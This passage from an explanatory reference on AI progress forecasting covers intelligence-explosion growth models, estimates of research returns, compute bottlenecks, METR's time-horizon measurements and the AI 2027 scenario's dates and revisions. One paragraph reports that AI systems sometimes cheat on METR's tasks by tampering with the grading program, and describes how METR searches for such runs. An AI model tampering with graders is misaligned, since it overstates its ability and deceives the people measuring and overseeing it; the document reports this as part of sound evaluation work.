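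- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a staff of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds only the same amount every year, so the percentage falls.

Jones assumed that β is above zero, which means that technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers grows too. A company that had fully automated its research would have a new way to meet this condition, because its researchers would be software running on chips. Suppose that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the effective number of researchers that the same chips can run. Then E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

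dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

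The ratio is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If one doubling of effort brings 1.4 doublings of quality, it also brings 1.4 doublings of the automated workforce, which is more than is needed for the next round. The exponent in the second equation, 1 + λ − β, is the power p from the three growth laws described earlier. Ord calls this exponent r, so his r is a different quantity from Chan and colleagues' r, although the dividing line is 1 for both.

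The assumption that E is proportional to A is safest when "better software" means software that needs less computing power to run. If each automated researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Improvements can also make each researcher more capable. In that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, which they admit is questionable. Ord points out that the efficiency interpretation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and doesn't model gains in intelligence. He treats it as a lower bound, since the same workforce could also work on making AI more intelligent.

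In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson assumed that AI already did all the research and asked whether r was above 1. Today people still do part of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

### Tenfold speed in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they got by averaging estimates from three fields of AI research. The ratio r is then about 1.39, and the difference λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

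Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The following doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Nine doublings take 17 months in total. Under the same equation, software quality becomes infinite in month 19, so their example stops close to the point where the equation must fail.

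The estimate of 1.40 for λ is odd because λ cannot exceed 1 in Jones's model, where it represents the waste that occurs when many people work at the same time. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. One likely reason for the odd estimate is that past data provide little information about λ and β separately. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, their growth rates can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β but not the size of either. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how fast.

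The table below applies the same equation to other values, always with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ | r | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 17 | 370-fold |
| 1 | 1.9 | 14 | 130-fold |
| 1 | 1.39 | 23 | 3,900-fold |
| 1 | 1.2 | 37 | 1 million-fold |
| 1 | 1.07 | 91 | 2 × 10¹⁵-fold |

Capping λ at 1 while keeping r the same adds six months. Lowering r makes much more difference. If r is 1.07, progress still accelerates, but it takes more than seven years to become ten times as fast, and by then the software would have to be about two thousand trillion times better. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, so an r barely above 1 could fall below 1 long before anyone noticed an explosion.

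Every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If software makes training only three times as efficient each year, which is the corrected rate from the discussion of Cotra's forecast, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the 17 months become 29.

### How many automated researchers

The example also leaves out a possible jump at the start, when AI first matches expert researchers and a company could run a great many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate the number of copies from tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On METR's research tasks, AI systems produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day.

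10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. If the figure for tokens per day of work is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including what now serves customers, would be used to run these researchers.

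If a company with 2,000 researchers gained 20 million more, it would have about 10,000 times as much labour. Taken literally, Jones's equation implies that research would immediately go 100 times as fast, even if λ were only ½. Chan and colleagues do not claim this, and they call the size and duration of any speed-up uncertain. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, so it is unclear whether the equations hold for a workforce that grows so much so suddenly.

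Counting twenty million researchers may also overstate how much they would contribute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only the total amount of research labour matters, some number of first-year computer science students could replace him. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The same objection applies to millions of copies of a system that lacks a necessary skill, but not if the copies are as good as the best human researchers.

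### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this in 2025 for three fields of AI. They measured software quality by the efficiency of training, and research labour by the number of different people who had published papers in the field. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third field. The last two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

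Counting authors can bias the estimate in either direction. If a field borrows many of its ideas from neighbouring fields, the count misses some of the labour behind its progress, and the estimate is wrong whenever those fields grow at a different rate. A count that is too broad includes labour that did not contribute to the field's progress.

Tadepalli collects other published estimates, some of which appear below with his own. Eth and Davidson gave only a range, from 1 to 4.

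| Source | What it measures | Central estimate of r | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

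Most of the central values are above 1, and the field closest to today's leading systems has the highest. This is some evidence for acceleration, but the studies overlap in method and subject, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Every range except the one for language models includes 1.

Tadepalli's own estimate is close to the boundary between the two outcomes. He puts the yearly gain in efficiency at about 2.5-fold, or 1.33 doublings, and the yearly growth in research staff at about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings, which gives a ratio of 1.07. His measure has an advantage because it mainly tracks the computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which determines how many automated researchers a company can run. The other estimates for AI use the computing power needed to train a model, and nobody knows whether research effort is equally effective at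 reducing the two.

The cost of running models is hard to measure as well. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about an explosion than all his other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

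r may be higher than these estimates because most of them cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They omit improvements to later training and to the tools that a finished model uses. The most serious reasons to think r may be lower concern computing power, which grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover.

### Experiments and computing power

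New ideas for training AI usually need testing, and tests use chips. A software-driven explosion remains possible if extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing their experiments more carefully. Otherwise, if a company had 20 million automated researchers, most of them would be waiting for test results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input can replace another. Its value changes the condition for an explosion:

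- If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and the condition is the familiar one, r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour helps less. If computing power has a weight of one half in research, for example, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling no matter how much labour a company adds. Progress then accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

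Whitfill and Wu consider that last possibility fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers' labor substitute for each other, uses records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two substitute easily, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee, and they did. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

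Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, assuming that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as a company's main training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. This calculation gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

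Data from the same companies and years thus suggest both that an explosion is plausible and that it is nearly impossible. Neither result is secure, because there are only 27 observations and the figures for research computing are rough. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and experiments used the other 90%. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, neither result is affected, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong.

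The first result is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line. They also note that if their first version were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it did so completely. The second version's estimate remains close to zero in most of their checks, although it depends more heavily on the assumed ratio.

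More efficient algorithms do not remove this bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let the main training run do more with the same chips, so an experiment of comparable scale still takes the same share of a company's computing power. Learning from small experiments would help. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But they would have to keep improving, because a one-off gain would raise the limit on research effort without removing it.

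Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found in 2025 that some of the best-known advances give large gains only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves training greatly when there is a lot of computing power but only slightly when there is little. The researchers argue that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on growth in computing power, which a software-driven explosion would lack.

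If progress with a fixed stock of chips slowed from the higher of those rates to the lower, r would fall by more than half. The estimate for language models, which is the best supported, would drop from 1.89 to about 0.84, below the threshold of 1. This calculation is pessimistic, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would still have a very large stock and could keep looking for methods that suit it.

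The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli counts only staff, whereas Cunningham and colleagues would weight staff and computing power by what companies spend on each. If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.4-fold a year, while computing power accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, research effort triples every year and Tadepalli's estimate falls from 1.07 to about 0.85. These shares are illustrative because companies do not publish enough about their spending to determine them.

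### Data, and tasks that resist automation

AI systems also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Developers have partly avoided the shortage by letting models attempt mathematics and programming problems and learn from whether their answers are right. This method suits AI research because an automated researcher can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. It suits biology less because a laboratory result may take months and still be unclear. The feedback loop could therefore continue despite a data shortage while progress in other fields falls behind.

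Another difficulty is that some parts of AI research may be hard to automate, in which case speeding up the rest helps less and less. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the cost of training is the sum of two parts and AI can improve only one. If the parts start out equal, even eliminating the one AI can improve only doubles the efficiency of training. They expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. A component may also already be close to its limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

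Tadepalli builds this problem into his model. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone is not enough because the tasks that still need humans limit the overall speed. If AI could do 90% of the work instantly but people had to do the rest, research would speed up only tenfold. Improving capability alone is not enough either, since spreading the same chips over more tasks does not create more automated researchers. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

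In this model, progress can keep accelerating even if some human work always remains, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. Each time AI takes over more tasks, the ceiling on research rises.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to measure how fast the human share shrinks. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that task lengths are distributed as they are in METR's 96 tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. His measure of returns for capability, which also has a threshold of 1, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

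Capability seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency, at 1.07, is on the borderline. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose his input ranges to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. His result for capability depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research as a whole. Those tasks are well defined and have measured human completion times. If the hardest parts of research are hard for reasons other than length, the human share will shrink more slowly than he calculates.

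A 2026 study by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues adds hardware to the loop. It shows that if AI automates research on both software and chips quickly enough, growth can in principle become infinite at a finite date, even if some tasks resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to add a loop through the economy, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. The strengths of these loops add up, so if software had an r of 0.8, overall progress could still accelerate if the other loops contributed more than 0.2. That acceleration would be slower, though, because people would have to build factories and power stations.

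### Training runs and the time round the loop

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers are available. The most important seems to be the main training run, which can last three months or more. Jones's equation ignores these delays because it treats every small improvement as if it could speed up research immediately. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, far less than one of today's training runs.

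Ord's August 2026 result, mentioned earlier in connection with population growth, applies here. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. If this time has a fixed minimum, only a limited number of rounds can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount.

The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. Halving it every round is enough, as in the earlier series that added up to four years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a month, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The amount gained in each round matters little. Adding one unit of capability per round is enough to reach infinity in a finite time if the rounds shrink fast enough, and no finite gain per round can make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

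Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could shrink indefinitely. The quickest loops, such as an AI system rewriting its own instructions and tools, take seconds, but those changes cover only a small part of what makes a system better at research. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson considered systems that make each successor a little faster to train, and they also expected the speedups to run out.

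Progress still accelerates when the infinity is removed. If each better system needs a three-month training run before it can join the research, the workforce grows in steps instead of continuously. With Chan and colleagues' values, a round-by-round calculation then has progress speeding up every round and reaching tenfold speed after about 27 months instead of 17.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten the delay. Developers can keep training an existing model instead of starting again, and they can make training more efficient so that a system reaches a given level sooner. The researchers have no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

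Ord expects progress to go through several phases. It starts as exponential growth at a pace set by human researchers, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches a limit on its abilities. This fits the known constraints better than hyperbolic growth that continues until it breaks down, although Ord does not estimate how long any phase would last.

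Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise from the data. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In Jones's equation, a rising growth rate leads to infinity, but in Ord's analysis the growth rate could keep rising for ever while the measure stayed finite. Measurements over a limited period cannot prove which course progress is on, and near the dividing line small errors change the prediction. Ord suggests that AI companies report how long their rounds of training take, since that time limits how fast the loop can run.

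He adds that AI could speed up research dangerously without an explosion in the mathematical sense. If AI research ran ten times as fast as people could manage alone, and never got faster than that, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

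## AI 2027 and the extrapolation of task length

The feedback equation applies only once AI can do the research, so a dated forecast also needs an estimate of when that will be. Since 2025, many forecasters have based that estimate on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, an AI able to replace programmers appears in early 2027, and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) follows within a year.

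### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already arrived at similar dates in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He counted orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) in effective computation, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. He estimated that each factor was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so their product grew about tenfold a year. He separately counted "unhobbling", changes that help a model better use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or more time to reason.

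By his estimate, OpenAI's models gained 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with 5 as his best guess. He thought a second jump of that size could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job, and that hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

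His growth rate has been accurate so far, and is close to the corrected figure of 10.7-fold a year given in the discussion of Cotra's forecast. The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker, because nobody knows how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from a researcher. METR's time horizon gave forecasters a scale with measurable units.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has four steps:

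1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The original set ran from one second to 16 hours of human work.
2. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average would.
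3. An AI system attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write a program that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any of them twice. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

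The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

In 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. By the middle of 2026, the usual estimate of the recent doubling time was four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

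### From twelve hours to a working year

Steady doubling from 12 hours in February 2026 gives the following dates. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | May 2028 | mid-2030 |

The first threshold is 3.8 doublings away and the second is 7.4. The seven-month trend therefore puts the first date a year later than the four-month trend does, and the second date two years later. A test in November 2026 should in principle have distinguished the two trends, since the horizon would by then be about 57 hours on the faster trend and 29 on the slower. But METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and both figures are well above that.

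The dates also assume a 50% success rate, which is too low for a company that wants to replace its human programmers. METR uses 50% because the middle of the curve is easiest to measure precisely. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's published figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio holds for later models, requiring 80% success delays every date in the table by about two and a half doublings, or ten months on the four-month trend.

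On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks that had mixed results.

### Limits of the measure

Some errors in the measurements would shift the dates without changing the trend. METR's contractors have no more background on a task than a new employee would. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that staff who know the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, horizons measured against experienced staff would be ten times shorter, but AI would make up the difference in 13 months if horizons kept doubling every four months.

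A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports the same conclusion. METR treats each human completion time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some experts cannot finish are harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One possible exception is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. Testing this would require unpublished data.

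Marcus makes a more basic objection, that completion time is a poor measure of difficulty. He is right that a long task can be easy, since copying out a telephone directory takes days but little skill. But METR's curves show AI systems failing more often as tasks get longer, so length is a usable guide to difficulty within this set of tasks.

It is much less clear that the tasks represent other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, AI does worse on messy tasks, and its results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. This difference may partly explain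 why, in Naam's figures from inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

AI systems also sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the program that grades their work. METR uses keyword searches and language models to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Counting a cheat as a success overstates the system's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the system might have been able to complete the task without cheating. The choice matters more at long task lengths, where a few results can shift the whole estimate.

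METR's task set has always had few long tasks. A January 2026 revision roughly doubled the number that take people more than eight hours, from 14 to 31, but in May an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the set could measure. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to pay experts to spend weeks on each one, and METR already relies on estimates for some tasks that no contractor has reliably timed.

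On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing useful tests is part of an AI researcher's job, so this last result bears directly on when AI could take over the research.

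### How AI 2027 reached its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. In one of the two published endings the company slows down, and in the other it races a Chinese rival and AI eventually kills everyone.

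Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had some standing as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute.

The scenario's first dated milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters expected it in March 2027, when AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. The best model in METR's first study had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and growth from one hour to a working year takes 11 doublings. Over 24 months, that means one doubling every 2.2 months on average, about twice as fast as the four-month trend, so the scenario assumes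 that each doubling takes less time than the last. This is why Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study, taken by itself, was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

The forecasters calculated the second date, for superintelligence, separately. They guessed how long human researchers alone would need to get from each stage to the next, and how many times faster research would go with the AI available at each stage.

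| Stage | Month in the scenario | Speed of research compared with humans alone | Human-only years to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

If the speed rises smoothly within each stage, the three stages take about 5, 3½ and 2 months. In total, 118 years of human research fit into ten months, and superintelligence arrives around January 2028, close to the date in the scenario. If all the speeds were half as high, the research would take 20 months and end in late 2028.

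No one has measured a research speed-up of 25 times, let alone 2,000. The figures must also account for the shortage of computing power for experiments. The superintelligence date is therefore much more speculative than the superhuman coder date, although the scenario specifies a month for each.

When *AI 2027* was published, its forecasters' medians were somewhat later than 2027, though many readers took that year to be the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, 2027 was only the most likely single year. The group added a note about this in November 2025. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the timelines, was more cautious and thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

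### titotal's criticism of the curve

The most detailed criticism of the timelines model came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It focused on the forecasters' "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon took about 10% less time than the one before.

Like the hyperbolic curves described earlier, this one reaches infinity at a fixed date, which is 40 months away if the first doubling takes four months. titotal pointed out that the starting horizon therefore hardly matters. The curve takes about 27 months to get from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, and only about 36 months if it starts from one-second tasks. With a constant doubling time of four months, starting from one second instead of one hour would add almost four years. A model that depends so little on what AI can do now is flawed,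 or at least needs strong independent reasons for its curve.

titotal found the forecasters' reasons thin, and added that the curve matched METR's historical data poorly when extended backwards. METR's own comparison supports him on this point, since an exponential fit its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. He also objected that the model let AI speed up research well before it had automated coding, using a formula with little evidence behind it, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated didn't show the curve their model used. He concluded that a complicated simulation built on so many guesses gave a false impression of rigour.

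Lifland replied within days. He accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, and corrected the model, but he defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that if AI ever becomes as good as people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite by definition, so at some point the curve has to rise faster than an exponential. He also argued that a person who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows when this faster growth begins, which the predicted date depends on.

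New data soon supported the critics. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the accelerating line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while the horizon of GPT-5, released that August, was 25 minutes. Another noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming test, by the end of the summer, when the best score was about 75%.

Lifland trusted his own model less than its critics supposed. The model's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was December 2028, but his personal forecast was 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model that he hadn't found. In August 2026 he judged 2030 the better forecast.

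### How the authors graded the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of each measurable quantity with the scenario's. Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and a later note raised this to about 75% as of July 2026. In the scenario, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

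The overall grade depends on how one averages. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while taking them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The categories also differ greatly in importance. Second Thoughts pointed out that the authors put uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, at only 17% of the prediction, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the total. This is a serious objection, since uplift drives the explosion in the scenario. A reply, apparently from one of the forecasters, noted that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since risen above the scenario's figure. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but it doesn't measure how much the systems speed up AI research.

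In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which the authors run, put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on the method. It considered the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, "very on-point", but much of what the scenario predicted for mid-2026 had not happened. China had not merged its AI projects under state control, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain had in the scenario. The scenario predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind, and the real gap was about seven. The largest numerical error was in where the public ranked AI among its concerns, which was much lower than predicted.

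### Why the dates moved both ways

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the two forecasters' medians moved later and then earlier. The event they forecast also changed. The Automated Coder is slightly easier to achieve than the superhuman coder, and the Superhuman AI Researcher is harder than either.

| Forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | somewhat later than 2027 | 2030 |
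| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates came mostly from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. titotal had criticised that part of the old model. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, had already concluded in November 2025 that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's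 second term. The revision could not support so firm a conclusion, because the forecasters had changed an assumption about research speed-ups and still gave earlier dates a substantial chance.

The move back began with the evidence and changes of opinion described at the start of this reference, including the four-month doubling time. In the same April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues also cited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which was selling at a rate of $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation, but noted that many other researchers expect it later.

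By August, the forecasters had come to prefer a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. With these values, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

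But the present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Surveys of Anthropic staff gave a factor of 4. If the true factor were 1.2, the same calculation would give a date a year later, about May 2029.

The forecasters also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods, including the one based on time horizons, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and of one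 by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

In November the dates moved again, this time because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by an amount that the scenario reaches only five months later. Uplift, which had been furthest behind in the February grades, was now ahead of schedule. Some of that change is probably real, given how much the models improved during 2026, but some must come from a difference in measurement. The February grade relied on the forecasters' own rough estimate of uplift, while the November grade relied on METR's. METR said the total change of pace could be a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

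Lifland's latest median is three years earlier than his first, even though it is for an event that is harder to achieve. In between, it had moved two years in the other direction. Revisions this large within twenty months suggest that any date from the group, including the current one, needs a margin of error of several years.

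## The laboratories' forecasts for 2028 and the evidence from inside them

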